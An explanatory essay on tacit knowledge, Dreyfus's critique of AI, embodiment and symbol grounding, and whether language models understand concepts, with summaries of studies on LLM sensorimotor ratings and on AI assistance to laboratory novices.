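A pianist cannot copy her skill into a pupil the way a company copies a trained model. Even if she explains a great deal, the pupil will still need years of practice. Several philosophers have concluded that much of what capable people know does not consist of facts. If they are right, a machine could store every fact in every library and still lack much of what people call intelligence.

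### Knowing how and knowing that

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle popularized the distinction between knowing *that* and knowing *how* in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He thought that knowing how to swim or tell a joke is a different kind of knowledge from knowing a fact, such as that Ithaca is in New York State. He was attacking what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that doing something intelligently means considering some truths and then acting on them.

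Gilbert Ryle's best-known objection to the "intellectualist legend" is that it leads to an infinite regress. Considering truths is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player, for example, may remember a sound maxim at the wrong moment. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of thinking, that act would require another, and nobody could begin.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* separates the premises of Ryle's regress argument. The first is that knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact, the second is that anyone who does it uses this knowledge, and the third is that using a fact means contemplating it first. Contemplating is also something one does, so it requires contemplating a further fact, and so on. Carl Ginet rejected the third premise. A man leaving a room uses his knowledge that turning the doorknob opens the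 door, but he turns it automatically, without thinking about that fact. If Ginet is right, Ryle refuted the view that people always think before they act, but know-how might still consist in knowing facts.

Ryle's followers can revive the regress argument by saying that people must at least know how to *use* the facts they have. Jason Stanley, a defender of intellectualism, replied that people would then also need to know how to use their know-how, so Ryle's view would face the same regress.

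Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the intellectualist view in 2001. They held that knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way in which you could swim. The obvious objection is that a beginner can know this and still be unable to swim. Her instructor might point to a swimmer and say, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too," and she might believe it. Stanley and Williamson answer that she knows the fact in the wrong way, by watching, and that know-how requires knowing it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics object that this phrase reintroduces know-how under another name.

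Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the phrase by comparing what it describes to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out. On her account, a swimmer has instructions for swimming and can perform every step in them. This is a reasonable defence of intellectualism, but it concedes much of Ryle's point, because no lecture could supply such instructions to someone who lacked the basic movements. It also suggests that nothing in the nature of know-how prevents a machine from having it, though the machine would need instructions suited to its own parts.

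Brain damage provides another test. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* discusses Henry M., who lost the ability to retain new facts after brain surgery but could still acquire new skills. In one experiment he learned to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved from day to day without remembering that he had done it before. If know-how were knowledge of facts, he should not have been able to keep it. An intellectualist can point out that someone had to tell him the task again each day, so he needed some facts to use the skill. Even so, the improvement did not depend on any fact he could report.

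### What people cannot tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge "tacit" and said that "we can know more than we can tell". His favourite example was recognising a face. A woman can pick out her brother in a crowd of thousands, but if the police ask her to describe him, her description will probably fit hundreds of other men of his age and colouring.

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty described an experienced organist who has to play an unfamiliar instrument, with more keyboards than his own and the stops in different places. After about an hour of practice, he is ready to perform. He has hardly had time to memorise the position of every stop, and reflexes trained on the old organ would send his hands to the wrong places. Merleau-Ponty concluded that the organist's body itself has learned its way around organs,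 and that a habit is neither reasoning nor a mechanical reflex.

Philosophers disagree about why tacit knowledge is hard to put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that for riding a bicycle the reason is merely speed. Physicists can state the laws that keep a bicycle upright, but a rider could not calculate with them fast enough to avoid falling off. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) objects that the obstacle is structural. It argues that a skill is impossible in principle to write down because it involves many quantities that change continuously and affect one another. That conclusion goes too far, since meteorologists write down equations for air pressure, temperature and wind, which behave in the same way. People usually cannot learn a skill by reading such equations, but Collins's explanation is enough to account for that.

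### Dreyfus against the rule-writers

Hubert Dreyfus turned these ideas into an argument about computers. His 1965 report for the RAND Corporation compared AI research to alchemy, and he expanded it into a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. The leading AI researchers then wanted to give machines explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. Mitchell quotes one of them, Herbert Simon, who said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

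Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not normally work by applying rules. In his view, they rely on a familiarity with the world that comes from having a body and growing up among other people, and that cannot be written down as a list of facts. He concluded that computers, which had only the facts and rules programmers gave them, would never match human skill.

The claim about lists rests on a regress much like Ryle's. Suppose a programmer gives a driving program the rule "slow down on ice". The program needs another rule for recognising ice, and exceptions for gritted roads and for a lorry sliding towards it from behind. Each exception needs its own conditions. The program also can't select the relevant facts until it has identified the kind of situation it is in, and it needs those facts to identify the situation. A human bystander who sees a man running along a railway platform can usually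 tell at once whether he is late for a train or escaping with someone's bag.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also described how people acquire skills. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), their study for the United States Air Force, used examples from chess, foreign languages and flying. Later versions of the model added a stage for the advanced beginner, making six.

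A *novice* applies rules to features that anyone can recognise. A learner driver reads the speedometer and works out how far to stay behind the car in front. An *advanced beginner* also notices things that only experience teaches, such as the sound of an engine under strain. The learner is then overwhelmed by how much there is to notice, and a *competent* performer copes by choosing a plan that determines what matters and what she can ignore. A *proficient* driver senses immediately that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or just lift her foot. An *expert* does what works without deciding. Pilots told the Dreyfus brothers that at this stage they no longer felt they were flying an aeroplane, only that they were flying, and that they performed worse if they stopped to think about it. *Mastery* originally meant moments of complete absorption in which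 an expert does better than usual. In the later versions, masters also experiment and extend what their field can do.

In the Dreyfus brothers' model of skill, beginners rely on rules that experts have mostly stopped using. This reverses the usual picture, in which people begin with particular cases and work up to abstract principles.

### Whether experts follow rules

Much of the evidence for the model comes from what skilled people report about themselves. But a person may follow a rule without knowing it. English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. The brothers admitted in 1980 that no argument in principle proved that the brain does not store experience as abstract rules. They said only that there was "not a shred of experimental evidence" that it does.

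They did cite one experiment in their favour. Psychologists asked 24 people to check a rule by choosing which of four items to turn over. When the rule was about sealed letters and fivepenny stamps, and the participants imagined themselves as postal workers, 22 chose correctly. When the same logical problem used arbitrary symbols, only seven did. This shows that people reason much better about familiar things, but they might still be using rules, and have better ones for letters than for symbols.

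The psychologist Fernand Gobet offers a rival account of expertise. He argues that chess masters have stored many familiar patterns, which let them recognise a position quickly and identify the moves worth analysing. He accuses the Dreyfus model of underestimating analysis. In *Commentary on Gobet (2018)*, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) reply that they never denied that experts search and analyse, and that an expert who is unsure what to do will stop and deliberate. The two sides are therefore fairly close on what experts do, and they disagree mainly about what goes on in the brain while an expert acts without deliberating.

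Dreyfus's premise about rules is well supported if it means that experts seldom consult rules consciously, but it remains unproven as a claim about the brain. Even the modest version was a problem for the AI of his day, because programmers could write down only what experts could tell them.

The "expert systems" of the 1980s were a practical test of this. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules. Mitchell recounts that the systems often failed in new situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that they were not aware of and so never mentioned. Dreyfus had rightly expected this kind of failure.

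*Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) gives everyday examples of what teaching leaves unsaid. Driving instructors don't tell pupils that the things they see in the mirror are behind them, and cookbooks don't explain how to tell a knife from a fork. The paper adds that no rule can explain how to recognize the smell of burning olive oil. A cook learns it when somebody says "That's it" as the pan begins to smoke.

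### Rules that nobody wrote

The olive oil example also shows where the argument against computers goes wrong. An engineer could attach a chemical sensor to a neural network and expose it to a thousand pans, labelling the ones in which the oil was burning. The network would adjust its internal numbers until it could recognize burning oil. It would have learned the smell roughly as the cook did, from examples, without anyone writing a rule for it.

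Dreyfus assumed that a computer has only the facts and rules that people give it, and learned networks have proved this false. A language model's chips do follow rules, but these are rules of arithmetic, not rules about burning oil or grammar. The model's skill is in billions of numbers that training has set. These numbers are explicit, since an engineer can print them, but reading them all would not make a person better at writing a letter. The success of these systems therefore refutes his conclusion about computers but supports his view that written rules were a poor way to capture skill.

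Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge if it contains implicitly represented rules that causally affect what it does. If a trained network contains such rules, an AI researcher of the 1960s might argue that skill may be a matter of rules after all, even though no one wrote them and no one can easily read them.

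*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) notes that Dreyfus faulted neural networks as well as symbolic AI for leaving out people's involvement in the world. He thought that a network would draw the wrong lessons from its examples unless it shared human needs and had a body much like ours. A network trained to detect tanks in pictures of woods, for example, might learn to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. This was a good warning, and researchers still find networks that succeed by such shortcuts. But language models now generalise in human-like ways across an enormous range of subjects without needs or a body, perhaps because they learned from text by people who had both.

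*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) takes up the criticism in his spirit, but accepts that modern networks escape the regress of rules about which facts matter. Their attention mechanism calculates how strongly each word in a text should affect the treatment of the others. The paper objects that the network computes relevance without caring about anything. This objection is close to Smith's complaint about reckoning and does not dispute the network's skill.

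Collins's better remaining objection concerns the social part of the background. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises his recent work with Thorne on how scientists decide which papers to take seriously. Physicists in a small specialty know who is careful and whose last three results turned out to be wrong, and they know it mostly from talking to each other. Collins and Thorne argue that language models cannot currently reach this knowledge. A model might learn a good deal of the gossip if the specialists recorded their conversations and gave it the transcripts, but it would still not be someone whose own judgement they had come to trust.

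### What Dreyfus got wrong

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) divided intelligent activity into four types and held that programmers could automate only two of them. It argued that significant progress on the other two "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only prototype. These two types included chess, because it has too many possible games to search completely, and the translation of natural languages.

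That prediction failed. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, running on digital hardware, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through positions. It did not play as people do, and Dreyfus could fairly say that it lacked the sense of the whole board that he had described. But he had predicted what computers would be unable to do, and he was wrong about that even if he was right about how people do it. Digital computers later managed translation and conversation too. A defender might count neural networks as the "different sort" because the brain loosely inspired them, but they are a different sort of program, running on chips that do ordinary digital arithmetic.

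Some of Dreyfus's contemporaries thought he was careless from the beginning. In an essay reprinted in Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert of MIT complained that Dreyfus classified as impossible "programs a beginner could write" and treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that there wasn't one. Anyone who lists permanent limits of machines runs this risk. On timing, though, Dreyfus did better than the people he criticised. Simon had predicted a computer chess champion by 1967, thirty years too early. But in 2007 Dreyfus declared that he had won and that the researchers had given up, a few years before deep learning transformed the field.

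### Why easy things are hard for robots

Computers have been slower to master physical skills than chess or conversation. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. His explanation for this, now called Moravec's paradox, is quoted at length by Mitchell. Evolution has been improving the parts of the brain used for seeing and moving for a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a recent, thin addition. On this account, that is why people find walking easier than algebra.

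The explanation is plausible for people, but it does not predict very well which skills will be hard for machines. Sight is among the oldest human abilities and conversation is a recent one, yet networks learned to recognise objects in photographs long before they could hold a conversation. The supply of examples probably matters as much as the age of the skill. The internet contains billions of pictures and sentences, but very few records of how hard a person's fingers press when picking up a wet glass. If this shortage is the main obstacle, it could shrink quickly once companies have enough robots collecting such records.

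Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, find that for now AI puts less pressure on the embodied skills of craftspeople than on office work, which fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's remark about manual dexterity. These are informed judgements, not measurements of what robots can do. A useful test would be to put one robot in many unfamiliar homes and record how often it finishes a job and how often a human operator has to step in, since a film of a robot folding a shirt shows neither rate.

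Driverless taxis, which carry passengers in several American cities, show that machines can already perform some physical skills. Driving was one of the Dreyfus brothers' examples. But a household robot has to handle nearly everything around it, which is unlike driving, where the task is mostly to avoid contact.

### Loading the dishwasher

Suppose a woman asks a guest to load the dishwasher. He first checks whether the dishes already in it are clean. Then he scrapes the leftovers into the bin, sets aside the wooden chopping board, and leaves the half-full cup of coffee beside her laptop because she is still drinking it. She did not tell him to do any of this. He also knows that "load" does not mean filling the machine with everything in the kitchen that would fit.

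Dreyfus would say that the guest supplies nearly all of the meaning from his familiarity with kitchens and hosts. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that what he supplies can't be put into words. A language model asked what to look out for when loading someone else's dishwasher can list most of these points and several more, because people have written about them. Acting on that list is much harder. The robot has to notice that a particular cup is still in use and grip a greasy plate without dropping it. Mitchell similarly writes that common sense requires having knowledge and also using it to recognise situations and guide actions.

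If engineers scraped the plates, removed the chopping board and set everything within reach before a robot's successful demonstration, they did much of what the guest did for himself. The robot may have real skill at gripping, but "it can load a dishwasher" then describes the robot and the engineers together.

### Novices in a laboratory

The roles are reversed when a language model gives the instructions and a person carries them out. Beginners can achieve a lot this way in work on a computer. Rousse and Scapini describe an eight-year-old who used AI tools to write and produce a complete song in one afternoon, and it was on Spotify within hours. She skipped the years of practice described in the Dreyfus model and missed most of what that practice would have taught her.

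Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this also works at a laboratory bench. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, without teachers, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group had produced each result.

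The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

With so few successes, the result is compatible with almost any effect except a very large benefit. Two more successes in the group with language models would have put it ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances of success to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

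People with language models did somewhat better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

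Some of the findings fit what Polanyi and Dreyfus argued. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle a flask without contaminating it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

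But growing cells was supposed to be the task that depended most on tacit knowledge, the kind a student picks up by working beside an experienced colleague. More than half of the people with only the internet managed it without one. A beginner with videos, materials and unlimited attempts can apparently acquire a fair amount of tacit knowledge, even if it is hard to put into words.

Assembling the DNA proved much harder. The models often gave people incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners did not know enough to spot the errors. These errors have little to do with manual skill, since a correct sequence is a fact that can be written down. Newer models may make fewer of them, so a trial with the models of 2026 could have a different result even if they were no better at conveying the feel of laboratory work.

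## Whether understanding a concept takes a body

A beginner who follows written instructions for growing cells already knows what "warm", "cloudy" and "sticky" mean, because she has seen and touched such things. A language model that writes the instructions has never touched anything, so many critics conclude that it doesn't understand its own words and that making it larger or faster will not change this.

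In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this worry its standard form, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He described someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner could go on for years without discovering that one of them means "horse". Grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it is about, and the problem is how a machine's symbols can be grounded if the machine relates them only to one another. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, points out that a language model trained only on text is in nearly the same position as the learner, because it represents each word by numbers that summarise which other words appear near it.

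Harnad and others argued that the senses must connect symbols to the world. On this view, as Chalmers (2024) explains in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, a machine's symbol "red" means red only if the machine has some way of seeing red. But other words can be learned from descriptions. In Harnad's example, a child who has seen horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognize a zebra the first time she sees one. So although this view requires some words to be learned from experience, a fairly small number of them could support a large vocabulary learned from descriptions.

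### Learning, storage and necessity

People who say that concepts are "embodied" make several claims, and they often use evidence for one to support another. The learning claim is that people acquire concepts through their bodies. The storage claim is that a concept consists at least partly of traces in the brain systems for sensing and moving. The necessity claim is that nothing without a body could have the concept. In this section, "body" means sensors and limbs, except where an experiment depends on acting and perceiving in a loop.

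These claims are independent. A girl may learn to count on her fingers, yet twenty years later her concept of seven may have nothing to do with hands. Even if human brains store the meaning of "kick" partly in the areas that move the legs, a different kind of mind might store it another way.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson are the best-known defenders of the learning claim for abstract concepts. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), they collected everyday phrases that describe one thing in terms of another, such as prices rising and falling, a friend being warm, or a debater attacking the weak positions in an argument. Lakoff and Johnson held that people also think this way. A child who pours water into a glass sees the level go up as the amount increases, and so comes to understand "more" through "up".

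Phrases like "high prices" are weaker evidence than they seem for the view that understanding a concept takes a body. Someone who hears that the price of bread is high doesn't think the price has a physical location, so she must know something about prices that she didn't learn from experience with heights. People can also keep using a phrase after they give up the idea behind it, as when they say that the sun rises even though they know that the Earth turns.

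The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou defended the storage claim in 1999. In his theory of perceptual symbols, a person who thinks of a car partly re-runs the brain activity of seeing, hearing and driving cars. His opponents hold that the brain translates experience into "amodal" symbols, which keep nothing of the sense they came from, much as the word "car" doesn't look like a car. Barsalou extended his theory even to the concept of truth. For example, a woman hears that the cat is on the roof, imagines the scene, then looks up and finds that it matches. In his view, her concept of truth is based on many experiences like this one.

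Some of what this tradition calls grounding does not depend on the body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, a 2025 review, lists features of the body, such as being right-handed, but also a person's current situation and regularities of the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity, which a machine could learn about without having hands.

Neither Barsalou's theory nor Lakoff and Johnson's implies that understanding a concept requires a body. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, cites Lakoff and Johnson's account of human concepts to support the view that any general intelligence, whatever it is made of, needs grounding. Bakshi admits that human intelligence is the only example available for study, and tries to filter out its accidental features by asking which properties every general intelligence would need, but that is the question in dispute.

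### Kittens, drawers and colours

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment on ten pairs of kittens. The kittens lived in the dark except for a few hours a day, when each pair was put in a cylinder with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements moved a small gondola carrying the other. Both saw much the same things, but only the walker controlled what it saw. Later the walkers stretched out their paws as a surface came near, and they avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. The passengers did neither reliably, though they caught up after two days of moving freely in the light.

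The passenger kittens had working eyes and limbs but had gone without the loop of acting and perceiving, so the experiment is good evidence that kittens need this loop to learn to guide their movements by sight. It provides much less evidence about concepts. A kitten that fails to put out a paw may still see the table, and nobody tested whether it had the idea of a table.

In a study published in 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak tested whether the body influences understanding itself. They asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand either towards the body or away from it. People answered "yes" faster when the hand movement matched the one the sentence described, such as a movement towards the body after "Open the drawer" or away from it after "Close the drawer". The effect also appeared with sentences about abstract transfers, such as one person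 telling another a story. People seemed to understand a sentence partly by preparing the movement it describes, as Barsalou's theory would suggest.

Eighteen laboratories later repeated one version of the experiment, following a plan registered in advance. Glenberg and Kaschak took part. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate, published in 2022, was essentially zero.

The storage claim lost one of its most famous pieces of evidence, but other evidence still supports it. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which damage to the motor cortex impaired people's processing of action words. That is hard to explain if the motor cortex contributes nothing to the meaning of those words. Chalmers describes a consensus that human thought uses both sensory and amodal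 representations, with the evidence strongly favouring amodal ones in abstract domains such as mathematics. The storage claim is therefore plausible for action words such as "kick" but doubtful for mathematical concepts such as "seven".

People who are blind from birth provide a test of the learning claim. The philosopher John Locke thought that such people might learn separate facts about colour, for example that marigolds are yellow, without understanding colour. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. Their blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, gave similar explanations, and drew similar conclusions about invented objects.

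A person can therefore have much of the concept of colour without sight. She may still lack something, since it seems she can't learn what red looks like from any explanation. She also has hands and ears, and has spent her life among coloured things and people who talk about them. The learning claim still fairly describes how most people acquire most everyday concepts, but for any particular concept, conversation can replace a surprising amount of direct experience.

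### How much a model knows about flowers

Language models have had much more conversation than anyone born blind, but much less experience. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that a lack of grounding does not automatically disqualify a language model as a model of the mind, because informed people disagree about the role of grounding even in human minds. It says researchers should instead check whether such models make mistakes with concepts for which grounding should matter.

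Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 English words. The human ratings had already been collected from thousands of people on eighteen scales. Seven scales covered qualities not directly tied to the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easily one can imagine what it refers to. Six asked how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The other five asked about actions of the foot, hand, mouth, torso and head. The researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked instead how much human beings experience each word.

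The study used a rank correlation to measure agreement, which is 1 if the model and the people put the words in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For pleasantness it was 0.90 with GPT-3.5 and 0.93 with GPT-4. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports only 0.38 and 0.58 for actions of the foot or leg. In general, the models matched people best on the scales that did not mention the body, less well on the senses, and worst on movement.

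In a second analysis, Xu and colleagues tested whether each run of a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. For 16 of the 28 combinations of a model and a non-bodily scale, they found no sign that the model agreed less. The same was true for only 4 of the 24 combinations for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4. On touch, sight and actions of the hand, GPT-4 even agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another. A model that gives something like the average opinion will be fairly close to everybody, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4 knows more about touch than people do. The result is still striking for a system without a body, and the study's title does not suggest it.

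GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. The gains were largest on the scales most closely related to sight, as would be expected if images helped. Agreement on how easily people can imagine a thing rose from 0.26 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4, and on the visual scale it rose from 0.27 to 0.76. Across all eighteen scales, how closely a scale related to sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and about 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. Ratings of touch improved too, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough.

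Images may not explain all of the improvement, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI has not published. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, object that language may already contain a great deal of sensory information. A model trained only on text therefore does not show what a mind would know without the senses, because it has learned from the reports of people who had them.

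### Two follow-ups from 2026

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, asked whether training a model on human reports could close the gap. They started with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its agreement with people on the visual scale was −0.08, slightly worse than chance, so training on images evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's visual ratings will match people's. They then trained it further on people's ratings of a set of words and tested it on other words.

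Wu and colleagues measured the overall fit by correlating the distances between pairs of words in the human ratings with those in the model's. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724 after training. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 for English words, so the model had learned something more general than a list of English answers. Training only on sensory ratings also improved its ratings of movement. But the training format mattered. A version trained on a question-and-answer task instead of ratings improved little, and its average similarity to people on individual words stayed at 0.16, compared with 0.41 for the version trained on English ratings.

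The extra training gave the model no new senses or limbs, only numbers that people with bodies had produced. Much of the gap that Xu and colleagues measured was therefore a lack of information about human experience, and a machine can acquire such information second-hand. The experiment doesn't show that the model used this information for anything other than ratings.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested the more spontaneous use of concepts. The word "art" might make people think of a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. They gave 293 abstract nouns to 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. Another model sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and purely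 verbal association. Human coders rechecked the answers of three leading models and got nearly the same results.

The models produced many more verbal associations than people do and far fewer answers about emotions and inner states. For each kind of answer, Chlapanis and colleagues checked whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from a model. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

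The comparison is a little unfair, because the human figures compare one crowd's average with another's, and averages vary much less than one person's answers. An individual would also fall below 0.97. But chance variation cannot explain why all the models lean towards verbal association.

When the same models instead rated 751 nouns on fourteen scales, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. The models could say how strongly people relate a word to emotion when asked, but they mentioned emotion unprompted less often than people do. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked categories such as social and sensory properties, and strengthening one of these features made a model mention more properties of that kind.

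These results support the learning and storage claims for humans. People who learn concepts through their bodies use them differently from systems that learn from text. Whether this difference amounts to a lack of understanding depends on what the understanding is used for. A novelist who relied mainly on verbal associations would write badly about grief, but an engineer could think about "availability" in the same way and still keep a computer network running.

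### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute over this claim to a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018.

In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It can manage small talk, and when A describes a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, it replies that the catapult is a cool idea, because B often said such things. Then a bear attacks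 A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, and those intentions always concern something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. A system trained on text receives only the expressions and has no way to discover the intentions. More text would not help, because it would supply only more expressions.

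Bender and Koller's argument includes a forecast that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave A's plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller reasoned that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say. But a network doesn't have to memorise replies if it can learn regularities that also apply to new cases, such as which materials bend and which snap.

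They can fairly answer that today's chatbots have learned from more than text, since developers also train them on images, people's judgements of their answers and the results of running programs. Bender and Koller said from the beginning that a system might learn meaning from text combined with some kind of grounding. They accepted that a collection of computer code offers partial grounding if it contains tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs, though they thought developers would have to equip the system to recognise such tests. Bender and Koller's argument therefore applies to hardly any leading system of 2026.

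That concession also makes it less clear that any large body of text consists only of form. Ordinary writing often describes an action together with its result, such as someone dropping a glass and having to sweep up the pieces, which makes it somewhat like a record of tests of how the world behaves. *Language writ large*, a 2025 paper written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, says that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, but suggests that constraints in human language at large scale may explain why their answers are so coherent. If so, language reflects more of the world's structure than the octopus story implies.

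Another reply is based on Putnam's point about brains in vats, that a word needs some connection with the thing it refers to. The octopus has such a connection to coconuts, because they affected A's eyes, A typed the word, and the signal travelled along the cable. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because some people in his community could tell them apart. A woman born blind means red by "red" for a similar reason. The octopus is worse off than either, since Putnam at least knew what trees look like and the octopus could not pick out a coconut put in front of it, but it could still learn a good deal about coconuts.

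Bender and Koller accepted that a program could succeed at a task without understanding. They wrote that if programs that learn to translate between two languages without seeing any translated sentences became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. This is consistent with their definition of meaning, but under a functional definition of intelligence such as Bostrom's, an octopus that gave good advice about bears would be intelligent to that extent.

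### A thinker with no senses

Chalmers argues that thought does not require senses. Critics of language models often assume that it does, and conclude that the models cannot think because they have no senses. Chalmers counts as a sense anything that provides input from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representations, including the body's awareness of itself. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses or even mental images.

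The idea goes back at least to the eleventh century, when the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully grown and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he could not feel them. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. As Chalmers notes, the man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has senses that he isn't using. No actual human being has been one either, and a baby with no working senses would very probably never learn to think. But Thomas Aquinas accepted the necessity claim only for human beings, not for minds in general. He held that everything in the human intellect comes from the senses, but he believed that angels think without them.

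Chalmers asks us to imagine an AI system that has no inputs and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and later proves that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to imagine this without contradiction. He holds that whatever we can imagine in this way is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, so he goes through the reasons someone might give for thinking such a system is impossible.

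One possible reason to hold that thinking requires the senses is that science might discover a hidden essence of thinking that involves them, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. An arithmetical machine without senses would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that our idea of thinking is so tied to human beings, and adds that a machine that schminked would be on a par with a person who thinks. Another reason is that all concepts might consist partly of sensory material, as Barsalou holds for human beings. Chalmers finds the evidence for this weak, and reports that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have amodal (non-sensory) concepts. Other philosophers hold that thinking depends on the environment, tools, the body or action. Chalmers accepts that some thinking does, but sees no good argument that all of it must.

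A critic can reply that a machine that produces theorems about primes without contact with anything is just a calculator, and that calling its steps "judging" assumes what Chalmers has to prove. Many philosophers also doubt that being able to imagine something shows it is possible. Chalmers describes his case as an overview and a challenge to opponents rather than a decisive argument. It does show that the necessity claim needs its own argument, because facts about how people learn and store concepts, however solid, cannot establish it.

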